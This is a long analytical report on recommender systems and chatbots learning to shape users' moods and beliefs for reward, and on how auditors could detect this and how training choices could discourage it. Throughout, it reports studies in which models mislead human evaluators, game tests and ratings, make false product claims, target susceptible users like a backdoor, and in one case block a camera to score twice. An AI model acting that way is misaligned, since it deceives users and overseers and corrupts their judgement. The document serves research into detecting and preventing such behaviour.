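The models barely improved at the tasks. In the reading task, they learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence. In the programming task, their programs became harder to read, and incorrect programs more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators worked about as hard as before, so carelessness does not explain the change.

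An evaluator's belief that an answer is right is part of their state, and their approval depends on that belief, so the reading result may be a case of state shaping within a single step. The programming result is a weaker case because the reward came from two automatic tests, which no one's belief could affect. The model learned to pass easy tests, and people happened to rely on similar tests.

The study's findings are in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the three experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, Wen maintains that the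 set-up was realistic. Until someone repeats the other two experiments with corrected code, the numbers in the table are poor evidence about ordinary training.

The critics accept the broader idea that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. In another copy of the post, they call this clearly true and say it has happened in real products. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's replies earned the top rating, an increase of 48%, while unverified claims and selectively true statements became more common in one of its tests. These results do not establish that one change caused the other.

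*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still treats Wen and colleagues' study as the closest earlier result to its own subject. It explains how training might reward invented references. If raters don't check the references, an answer that only looks well sourced earns the same approval as one that is, and developers leave out this checking because it is expensive.

Meta's experiment with hearts is still better evidence than any of these studies for learned behaviour that changes real users' responses at scale, although it did not measure how those users felt.

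### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

A sceptic can fairly object that simulated users exaggerate the danger. They follow rules that researchers wrote, and they rarely get bored and leave.

In the experiment with two squares, the adversary got the simulated person to choose the target 76.4% of the time and real people 70% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so roughly three-quarters of the simulated effect carried over to real people. This was a favourable case, because the simulation was based on records of hundreds of people doing the same task. An adversary trained on a Q-learning program instead of this simulation got the simulated person to choose the target only 58% of the time. A strategy learned on a poor imitation of people may therefore mostly fail on real people.

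Tests that use language models to play users can also give misleading results. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently.

The usual reply is that a system doesn't need to influence most people. In the earlier simulation where only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat those users differently. An average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, like the one on Facebook, could mean that everyone's mood changed very slightly, or that 2% of users' moods changed by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change. The published averages don't show which is closer to the truth.

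In the companion-app experiment, participants who received the plea not to leave stayed for an average of 42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 91. Since nobody can stay for less than zero seconds, some must have stayed far longer than the rest. A system rewarded for time spent could benefit from such users without identifying them, as long as the plea did not drive too many others away.

A system has to recognise susceptible people to treat them differently, and the evidence that it could is weak. Sabour and colleagues found that participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful financial options. Most of the other links they examined between personal traits and harmful choices were too weak to rule out chance, and 233 participants are too few for a reliable profile of susceptible people. In the simulation with gameable users, by contrast, the model usually received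 a description that revealed which users were gameable.

But experiments on people can also understate the danger. For ethical reasons, Sabour and his co-authors excluded people who might have found the study distressing because of their physical or mental health, and they explained the manipulation to participants afterwards. A companion app does neither, and it may talk to the same lonely person every night for a year.

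## How to detect state shaping in a trained system

An auditor of a trained system has to work out whether it chooses what to show people first because of how that affects their later responses. The most direct test is to retrain the system without the later response in its reward, then compare the two versions on real users.

### A test with two policies

Suppose the news app shows each reader an article and then an advertisement for burglar alarms. Its developers train two copies of the policy that chooses the article, starting from the same model and using the same records. The reading copy and the click copy both earn reward for reading value, but only the click copy earns an additional point if the reader later clicks on the advertisement.

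The developers then assign each reader at random to one of the copies. Every reader sees the same advertisement, in the same place and after the same delay, whichever article they read. Between the article and the advertisement, a random half of each group answers a short question about their mood.

Suppose 2.3% of the click copy's readers click, compared with 2.0% of the reading copy's. With the average click rate of 2.15%, the earlier sample-size rule gives

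n ≈ 16 × 0.0215 × 0.9785 / 0.003² ≈ 37,000

readers in each group. In groups of that size, the gap is about 850 clicks against 740.

Readers got one copy or the other at random, so the gap is good evidence that the click copy's articles caused extra clicks. It is weaker evidence that the click reward led the copy to choose those articles, because two training runs can end differently by luck, as they did in the earlier Q-learning experiment. The developers should therefore train several copies of each kind. With five of each, the probability that every click copy would get more clicks than every reading copy by luck alone is 1 in 252.

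The survey shows whether a difference in mood accompanied the extra clicks. With about 18,500 answers from each group, the developers could reliably detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The largest effects in Facebook's experiment were 0.02, and detecting a difference that small would take about 40,000 answers per group. Even if the survey finds no difference in mood, the click copy may still be shaping readers' attention or their beliefs about burglary.

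### Whether mood caused the clicks

Even a clear difference in mood does not show that mood caused the extra clicks. Suppose the survey and the click records give these results:

| | Click copy | Reading copy |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who say they are worried | 40% | 30% |
| Click rate among worried readers | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Click rate among other readers | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Click rate overall | 2.3% | 2.0% |

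The click copy worries an extra 10% of readers, and worried readers click 3 percentage points more often. Multiplying the two gives 0.3 percentage points, which is the whole gap.

But the table could look the same if worry had no effect on clicking. Suppose the extra 10% are people who live alone. The click copy's article about burglaries worries them. They also learn from it that alarms cost less than they thought, which raises their click rate from 1.1% to 4.1%. The worry and the extra clicks occur in the same people, but neither causes the other.

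Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, define the quantity that the developers want. For one reader, it is

Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

where Y is whether she clicks, t is the copy that chose her article, and M(1) and M(0) are the moods she would be in after the click copy's article and the reading copy's article. The formula keeps the article the same and changes only the mood. Nobody can observe both terms, because a reader cannot read one article and end up in the mood that the other would have produced. When mood and response each have two possible values, as here, random assignment of the article cannot establish even whether the average effect through mood is positive or negative.

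Imai and his co-authors illustrate the problem with an experiment by Brader and colleagues that has almost the same structure. Participants read a news story about immigration, answered questions about their anxiety and then gave their opinion on immigration policy. Those who read a negative story with a picture of a Latino man were the most anxious and the most opposed to immigration. The story may have changed their opinions by making them anxious, but the experiment alone cannot rule out that it changed them in some other way.

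Researchers usually deal with this problem by making an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The first is that chance decided which article each reader saw. The second is that, among readers who saw the same copy's articles and were alike in everything recorded beforehand, mood is unrelated to any other reason for clicking. *Mediation Analysis in Online Experiments at Booking.com* (2018) notes that a randomised experiment guarantees the first part. The second part must still be assumed, and the readers who live alone violate it.

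Companies already do this kind of analysis for behaviour they can log. Yin and Hong (2019), in *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, describe tests at the online marketplace Etsy in which a new recommendation panel got more clicks but people clicked less on ordinary search results. They wanted to know how much the lost search clicks had reduced sales. They call the second part of the assumption unverifiable, and warn that one change to a website often has a "fat hand", meaning that it alters many things at once. Their method allows for unmeasured consequences, but only by assuming that all the relationships are linear. The effects of mood could well be nonlinear, since the same mood may help sell one product and reduce sales of another.

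A better approach is to change mood separately from the article. Imai and colleagues propose randomising both, but they acknowledge that emotions are hard to set precisely, so they also propose designs in which experimenters only encourage a particular state. The news app could show calm landscape photographs to a random half of each group between the article and the advertisement. If the click gap shrinks in that half, mood becomes a more likely explanation. This test assumes that the photographs affect clicks only through mood, but they might also make readers forget the price of an alarm. The result would mainly apply to readers whom the photographs calmed.

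### Rival explanations

Useful information, such as the price of alarms, can increase clicks even if mood has no effect. To test for this, editors could write a plain and an alarming version of the same article, with identical facts, and randomly assign readers to them. If both versions lead to the same number of clicks, the facts are probably responsible rather than mood. Many readers would welcome a policy that learned to inform them before offering them something.

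The design excludes most state targeting. The click copy cannot pick a more suitable advertisement or wait for a better evening, and random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of moods at the start. The developers can check this by asking a separate random sample of readers from both groups about their mood before they read the article. If the click copy's readers are more worried before reading, either the random assignment failed or the policy still partly controls when people take part.

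Self-selection can create a gap even when no reader becomes more likely to click. Suppose both copies get 740 clicks, but the click copy's articles cause 4,800 people who would never have clicked to close the app before the advertisement appears. The other 32,200 then have a click rate of 2.3%. The developers should therefore divide each copy's clicks by the number of readers assigned to it, not by the number who saw the advertisement. They should also compare how many people in each group answered the survey, since the most upset readers may have skipped it.

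Chatbot users write the messages whose answers they later rate, so selection can begin before the first reply. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and rate them highly because they like detail. Someone comparing ratings in the logs might conclude that jargon pleases everyone. Developers running a two-policy test of a chatbot can prevent this by assigning each user to a copy before the conversation starts.

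Asking about mood can also change it. A reader who notices that the article made her worried may discount the feeling, as Schwarz and Clore's theory predicts, and the question would weaken the effect the developers want to explain. They can check by comparing the click gap in the surveyed and unsurveyed halves, but this takes many more readers. Even if the question completely removed a gap of 0.3 points, they would need about 150,000 readers per group to detect the change reliably. With fewer, they should treat the unsurveyed half as their main evidence on clicks. Giving that half an equally long question about something dull would keep the pause before the advertisement the same in both halves.

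### Judging harm by what happens later

Clicks and moods do not show whether readers were worse off. Suppose one in ten people who click buys an alarm, which gives the click copy 85 sales and the reading copy 74. If readers return 26 of the click copy's alarms and 7 of the reading copy's, they keep 59 and 67. The click copy has then sold more alarms, but fewer people have decided to keep one. In groups this large, chance could easily explain the difference of eight in alarms kept, but it could hardly explain the difference in returns.

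For a subscription, developers could count cancellations instead. They could also ask buyers a week later whether they regret the purchase and whether they mind that the app chose the article to help sell it. Counting returns alone could miss buyers who regret buying the alarm but find it too much trouble to return.

These measures work well for moods, which are temporary, but they are much less useful when a system has permanently changed someone's beliefs or tastes. Bob would not cancel a subscription to conspiracy videos once he believed them, and Alice is content with her unhealthy meals. In such cases, the rate of regret may be low only because the influence worked.

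### Changing the horizon, the baseline and the user's profile

Developers can also vary how much weight training gives the click, rather than removing it from the reward. In the earlier example of the calm and the unsettling article, the unsettling one scores higher only when γ is above 2/3. If copies trained with different values of γ switch to unsettling articles at about that point, that is stronger evidence of state shaping than a difference between two copies, because few other explanations predict where the switch occurs.

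This test needs more than two horizons. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who compared horizons of 5 and 20 would find no influence at either. The developer must also change only the horizon, unlike in Taobao's live test, where the two systems also used different algorithms.

An easier test is to leave the trained policy unchanged and remove the advertisement from some visits. If the policy worries readers because worry leads to clicks on the advertisement, it should stop doing so when there is no advertisement. This works only if the policy's inputs indicate whether an advertisement is coming. Otherwise it will choose the same articles either way.

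The reading copy also selects articles and may change moods as a side effect, so it is not a no-action baseline. A third randomly assigned group could see the articles in the editors' order. Suppose 22% of that group are worried, compared with 30% of the reading copy's readers and 40% of the click copy's. Then training on reading value raised the share of worried readers by 8 percentage points, and including the click in the reward raised it by another 10. An auditor who compared only the click copy with the editors' order would attribute all 18 points to the advertising. The editors' order still only approximates no action, and so does an empty page, since a reader who finds nothing in the app will probably read the news somewhere else.

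Developers can also hide each reader's profile from the click copy, or swap it with another reader's, chosen at random. If the click gap remains, the articles draw clicks from readers in general. If it disappears, the copy had been fitting articles to individuals, either to match their existing state or to change it. The mood survey can help show which.

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a short description of each user helped the model identify the gameable ones. If an auditor removed the description, the model should give harmful advice less often to gameable users or more often to the others.

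However, a model may still identify a user whose profile is hidden. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, report that models can identify some authors from their writing style alone, and that coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address into the text the model reads. When the apparent user was a well-known AI researcher, some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, reported less confidence about their own behaviour and were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. Safety researchers who test a chatbot from their own accounts may therefore get different answers than ordinary users do.

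### Small groups inside a large average

Suppose a chatbot lowers the mood of 2% of its users by 30 points on a 100-point scale and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The average falls by only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. If users' moods have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 0.03 standard deviations, the smallest difference that a study with 18,500 answers per group could reliably detect. Among the affected users, the drop is 1.5 standard deviations, which a study could detect with about ten people per group.

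The gap between click rates of 2.0% and 2.3% could come from 1% of readers becoming 30 percentage points more likely to click. The publisher would earn the same if every reader became 0.3 percentage points more likely to click, but a regulator would probably care more about a large effect on a few readers.

Finding the affected users is difficult. If developers test 100 subgroups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in each, they should expect about five false alarms even if the system affects nobody. To reduce false alarms, they can choose a few groups in advance, such as people who talk to the chatbot late at night, or search for groups in one half of the data and check the results in the other half.

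Standard safety tests are likely to miss behaviour that depends on who the user is. Williams and colleagues liken their models' learned behaviour to a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular cue is present, although no attacker had planted this one. The manipulative models often scored no worse on public tests for flattery and toxicity than they had before training. Tests therefore need to include the cues that trigger the behaviour. For example, an auditor could send the same message with and without a sentence suggesting that the user depends on the chatbot, and compare the answers.

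### Looking inside the model

People with access to a model's internal workings can look for its estimate of the user's mood. A language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers, and a probe is a small classifier that tries to recover some fact from those numbers, usually by taking a weighted sum. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found that probes this simple can read a user's apparent gender, age, education and socioeconomic status from the internal representations of several chatbots that anyone can download.

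Mood changes faster than those traits. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) include it among 13 beliefs about the user that they read and edit in three small models. They show a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether she seems neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited. They then train one step to compress the model's internal state after the conversation into 128 numbers, and a second to add these to the internal state of a copy that has not seen the conversation, until the copy gives the same answers as the original. The copy gets information about this user only from those 128 numbers, so the researchers can read and change the model's beliefs there.

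In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits reversed 78% of the model's answers about the user. Editing the full internal state reversed 21%, and random edits reversed 13%. But these figures cover all 13 beliefs, and mood is only one of them. The edits also changed 37% of answers about untargeted beliefs, so editing the model's estimate of a user's mood might also alter its estimate of her income or her trust in AI.

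The model's assumptions about the user affected whether it refused requests, as well as how it described the user. When Holmov and colleagues made the model treat the user's intentions as harmless, it refused 62% of harmful requests instead of 98%.

A probe can also score much higher in development than in use. Earlier researchers often trained probes on messages to which they had added explicit or stereotyped clues about the user. One such probe for Llama scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained their probes on natural conversations and scored about 0.7 on them. That score measures agreement with the model's own assessment of the user, which may be wrong about how she feels.

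Another problem is that emotion probes may respond to someone or something other than the user. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. In one example, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from a safe one to a life-threatening one, the model's representation of "terrified" became more active although the user still sounded happy, so an auditor would be wrong to read it as the user's mood.

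The team found separate representations of the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion, neither of them specific to the user. They also trained a probe to follow a speaker's mood throughout a conversation. On test dialogues like those used in training, it chose the right emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. An auditor cannot yet rely on a probe like this to track a user's mood from the first message to the advertisement.

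A considerate chatbot also needs to track the user's mood, so even a perfect mood probe would not be evidence of state shaping. Intervening on the model's estimate of that mood could show more. Suppose a shopping chatbot talks about burglaries before it recommends an alarm, and an experimenter edits its internal estimate so that the user already seems worried. The chatbot should now go straight to the recommendation if it talks about burglaries in order to worry people, but it should still talk about them if it does so because the user asked about crime in her area. This applies Ward and colleagues' test of intention, described earlier, to a state inside the model.

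A chatbot that carried on might still be shaping the user's state, because models do not always act on the beliefs that probes find. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers edited models' beliefs about their opponents' strategies in repeated games. The models' strategies moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, but in a game called The Chameleon the edits worked no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the beliefs influence the models' actions, but only weakly.

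Probes can also analyse conversations that a different model produced. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained a probe on the internal states of a small Llama model, using about 100 invented conversations in which persuasion succeeded and about 100 in which it failed. They applied it to real conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity. In one, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion dropped sharply when the person refused, but rose again when the two wished each other a nice day. Meta's model for predicting hearts made a similar mistake about goodbyes. The probe is fast enough to search thousands of transcripts for the moment when someone's attitude changed, but a person should then read those passages.

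Models' written reasoning may also provide evidence of state shaping, but this evidence is becoming weaker, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Who can run which test

| Test | What it needs | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two policies or several horizons | Training data, retraining and control of what users see | No |
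| Surveys of mood and later regret | Willing users | Yes |
| No-action baseline | Control of the feed, or a setting that turns recommendations off | If the setting exists |
| Hiding or swapping profiles | Control of what the system receives | Only roughly, with new accounts |
| Searching for small subgroups | Records from tens of thousands of users | Rarely |
| Probes and edits inside the model | The model's weights | For open-weight models |
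| Probes on transcripts | Conversations that users have agreed to share | Yes |

Outsiders can use random assignment without a company's help. They could recruit volunteers, ask a random half to turn off personalised recommendations for a month, and compare the two halves' moods, purchases and returns. This would measure the whole recommender's effect, whether or not it learned to have that effect. With a few hundred volunteers, the experiment would detect only large effects.

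Auditors can also send the same request from accounts with different histories. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's visible choices can reveal how stored information about a user influenced them, even when that information is hidden. An auditor could create one account whose history suggests a lonely user and another whose history does not, then ask the chatbot on each account the same question about whether to end the conversation.

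Researchers could also study products that sell an advertising-free subscription by randomly assigning volunteers to free or paid accounts and comparing the articles or answers they receive. If the free version showed more unsettling material just before advertisements, that would be reason to suspect state shaping. It would not be proof, because the company might use a different model for paying customers. Only the company could say whether it does, and whether advertising clicks were used to train either model.

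## Training choices that invite or discourage state shaping

Before training starts, developers decide what a system controls, when its reward arrives, what it knows about each person, what data it retrains on and how they will choose between versions. Each of these decisions can make state shaping more likely. The table grades the evidence that each condition matters with real people, not only simulated ones.

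| Condition | How it invites state shaping | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimiser controls both context and outcome | It can accept a worse article in return for a click on the advertisement | Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary repaid people generously, then kept what they went on to invest | Moderate |
| Reward arrives after several interactions | Training can credit an early message with a later response | The same experiment, and recommender simulations by Carroll and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans | Moderate |
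| The system knows the individual | It can limit its influence to the people on whom it works | Williams and colleagues' model treated the 2% of simulated users who were gameable differently | Weak |
| The system retrains on reactions to its own outputs | Each round reinforces whatever people rated highly in the last one | Meta's chatbot earned 28% more hearts in a live test | Strong for the system's behaviour, weak for users' states |
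| Developers select versions on long-run metrics | Selection favours versions whose early choices pay off later | Krueger and colleagues' simulations | Weak |

The first two grades depend on the same investment game. One adversary both made the repayments and kept the profit over ten rounds, so the game can't show how much each condition contributed. The simulations isolate the effect of the horizon, but the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users change. The third condition, knowing the individual, gets a low grade because Sabour and colleagues found few reliable signs of susceptibility in real people.

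A news app can meet all five conditions. One model picks both the article and the advertisement using data about the reader, updates every night on her clicks, and competes each month with other versions on revenue.

### A shorter horizon, or no advertising reward

The simplest remedy is to end the reward count before the advertisement appears. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a myopic recommender shifted users' tastes less but got 24% less engagement.

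A short horizon doesn't prevent influence within a single step, and it can prolong a change that something else began. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a myopic system would not push Bob toward conspiracy theories while he dislikes them, but if he already believes them when he starts using it, it would keep showing them to him. Developers can also accidentally reintroduce a longer horizon by choosing between myopic versions based on monthly clicks.

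The news app would also have to choose the article and the advertisement in separate steps. Training would then ignore the clicks that an unsettling story gains, but it would also ignore the visits that a misleading headline loses.

The publisher could also give the article system a long horizon and leave advertising out of its reward. Everitt and colleagues' proof implies that this system would have no incentive to control readers' moods, provided that moods affected nothing else in its reward. In the invented two-policy test, the reading copy, which had such a reward, got 13% fewer advertising clicks.

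The publisher would also have to keep substitutes for advertising revenue out of the reward, and keep revenue out of the monthly comparison between versions. Even then, rewarding reading value may still encourage some shaping, since the reading copy also worried more readers than the editors' order did.

The support for a shorter horizon comes from simulated users, and that for separation comes from a proof, so neither remedy has evidence here from real people's moods.

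### Ignoring reward that comes through the user's state

Some articles raise ad clicks in ways that readers would welcome, such as by explaining what alarms cost. A publisher might therefore want to keep ad clicks in the article system's reward and exclude only the effect that comes through readers' mood. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes how to do this. Developers first label part of the state "delicate", meaning that they can't easily say what it should be and that deliberately influencing it could do harm. During training, they then score each action as if the delicate state had changed the way it would have after a default action.

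In the paper's illustration, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still in the way, so it gives the short path no points and takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for another reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path. The method therefore discourages state shaping but still allows state targeting.

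For the news app, the delicate state would be the reader's mood, and the default would be the calm article, which the editors usually choose. Training would score the unsettling article on its own reading value, but would use the click rate of a reader in the mood that the calm article leaves. In the earlier numerical case, with the click at full weight, this lowers the unsettling article's score from 0.13 to 0.10, below the calm article's 0.12. The app could still show an alarm advertisement to a reader who arrived worried about a burglary next door.

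The researchers tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They changed only the score that the outer loop used to select recommenders, calculating it as if recommendations had not altered users' interests. They estimated those unaltered interests in three ways:

- by keeping each user's interests as they were at the start;
- by simulating how interests would develop under random recommendations;
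- by assuming that each user's favourite topic slowly becomes more of a favourite.

All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it later. A publisher comparing versions of its recommender could apply the same idea by estimating how many clicks each would have received from readers in their default mood.

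That estimate is the difficult part because it depends on the combination of article and mood that Imai and colleagues describe, which cannot be observed. When effects build up over several steps, experiments alone cannot identify the quantity, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions.

The method also doesn't prevent side effects. Even a recommender that chose at random changed the simulated users' interests. The researchers therefore require the delicate state to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already resist many influences. Mood seems less likely to be stable, because a story about burglaries can frighten a reader even when it was shown for another reason.

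### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

A penalty on how far a person has changed can also cover side effects, because it applies whatever the reason for the change. Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender on the sum of three scores for each item a user chose: how well it matched the user's tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that pulls users far from the last two sets of tastes loses more on those scores than it gains on the first.

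| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty | Myopic, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
| Users' original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 | 3.61 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 3.10 |
| Total, from unrounded scores | 6.33 | 16.05 | 12.90 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%. The penalised recommender's higher total was expected because it trained on that total, but the result shows that training can find such a policy and roughly how much engagement it loses. The penalty also worked when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from old records, where engagement was 5.48 with the penalty and 6.40 without it, a loss of 14%.

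These users were simulated, and the method needs a rule for inferring tastes from choices. Developers would find that rule hard to get right for real people. The baselines are also debatable, because a recommender scored only on users' original tastes would have an incentive to stop those tastes from changing. It would be penalized, for example, if its recommendation led someone to love opera.

Dean and Morgenstern make preserving the user's tastes the goal. They prove that, in their model, a recommender that knows a user's initial tastes can choose a mix of items that leaves them roughly unchanged, if the catalogue is varied enough. A recommender that doesn't know the user's tastes has to learn them from the user's reactions, and each item it shows to do so shifts those tastes a little. The work is theoretical and uses no data from users.

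The news app could use a simpler penalty that deducts a fixed amount for each additional worried reader. In the previous section's example, the click copy gained 0.3 clicks per 100 readers and worried 10 more of them than the reading copy did, so a penalty above 0.03 points per worried reader would outweigh the gain. But if the survey measured only worry, the app might learn to make readers angry instead. Williams and colleagues' model adapted similarly: after a filter removed its lies, it learned to discourage users from booking.

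### Planning through an overseer's approval

Myopic training removes useful foresight along with harmful foresight. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to restore the useful part. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how much the step will help later. Later rewards don't affect the training of earlier steps, so the system learns a long plan only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

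The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs passed. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate set of thorough ones. In a simple grid world, an agent with a longer horizon learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, but the fully myopic agent did not.

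The third environment is the most relevant to state shaping. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a teacher's finances neutrally when the teacher was Welsh, but described the same finances more doubtfully when the teacher was English. With MONA, it made about the best decisions possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference.

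The method failed when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers let a frozen model make the decision after each rewrite and used the result as the approval score. The trained model learned to sway the frozen model's decision through the sentiment of its summary, although it was still optimising a single step. An article that worries a reader before an advertisement works in much the same way. However, none of the three environments included a person whose mood or beliefs could change.

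In the news app, an editor would rate each proposed article before anyone read it, considering how it might affect readers, and the article system would train only on the article's immediate reading value and the editor's rating. The editor would have to ignore click forecasts, because a forecasting model trained on past visits would predict more clicks after the unsettling article, and an editor who relied on it would unknowingly approve state shaping. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar warning about overseers who delegate to prediction markets.

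They also say that MONA can't prevent influence within a single step, such as flattery, and that it leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer. A system trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, because the overseer won't approve an excellent move that nobody understands. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

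### Ratings given after the outcome

Another approach is to ask people for their rating after they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and that the advice can distort the prediction. For example, a shopper who believes a chatbot's false claim about a television will rate the chatbot highly before the television arrives, but less highly after discovering that the claim was false.

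Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation adds a simulated outcome before each rating. The researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, using a larger Llama model to play the customer, simulate the purchase and rate the service. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. When trained on immediate ratings, the assistant learned to claim that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although none of them did. It admitted that none had it when it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome.

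The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people in a mock shop. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product. The researchers scored each decision −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the full 1 for the best price.

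| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, yet they rated it just as highly at the time. This is the only remedy described here that has been tested on real people. The test measured their satisfaction and choices but not their mood, and the purchases were imaginary. The assistant's false claims probably worked by changing what shoppers believed, but the researchers did not measure those beliefs directly.

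Farquhar and colleagues criticise hindsight feedback because it rewards whatever leads to a good outcome rating, including plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Liang and colleagues reply in effect that a simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the product, so the assistant gains nothing by misrepresenting the product. That is true of claims about a television's resolution, but not when the assistant's influence changes how the person judges the outcome, as with Bob, who would rate conspiracy videos highly even in hindsight.

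The news app could reward its article system for alarms that buyers still have after a month. In the earlier invented figures, the click copy got more clicks but buyers kept fewer of its alarms, so this reward would favour the reading copy. Training would be slower, because the publisher would wait a month for each result and have far fewer sales than clicks to learn from.

### Eight objectives and what they permit

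These remedies differ on which version of a person should judge a system's actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and work out what a system would do under each. Bob, who might become a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, who is reluctant to exercise, share a column in the table because their numbers are identical. A third person, Derek, longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one.

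| Objective | Who judges each step | Influences Bob or Diana? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Yes | No |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes |
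| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, who must develop as they would have without the system | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting one step | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the developer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | No | No |

Under real-time reward, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 100 points over three steps, while doing nothing scores 30. The constrained objective adds up the same scores but requires Bob to develop as he would have without the system. This rules out turning him into a believer, so the best remaining plan is to do nothing. The same constraint keeps Diana on her couch, and in both cases it lowers the total by 70 points. Many people would welcome the outcome for Bob but regret it for Diana.

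Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, an objective that allows a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. Original Bob scores each conspiracy video 110 points below inaction, so he vetoes them all. Tired Diana vetoes every nudge. ParetoUD still permits action when the versions agree, so the chatbot user who preferred plain answers in either mood could have them if she also preferred them to no answer.

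Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives and shift penalties closest to the natural-shifts objective. Both protect Bob, but they could still reward a system for pushing Derek into a life he would hate, if he would have kept his ambition without the system. With initial reward, if Bob is a believer when the developers first ask what he wants, the system will work to keep him one. Asking him again later may not help, because he will say he wants more of the same.

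A publisher could apply the constrained objective by ranking articles on expected clicks, but only among those that leave readers about as worried as the editors' order would. If it tolerated no extra worry, few articles might qualify, and if it tolerated some, it would have to judge how much influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must choose between doing very little and deciding for themselves which influence is legitimate.

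### What restraint costs, and whether customers will enforce it

Most of these remedies lower a metric that companies try to raise. The shift penalty reduced engagement by 14% to 30% in simulation. Alibaba's long-horizon system brought advertisers 9% more revenue than its myopic predecessor. The longer horizon may account for only part of that gain, but advertisers would notice losing even half of it.

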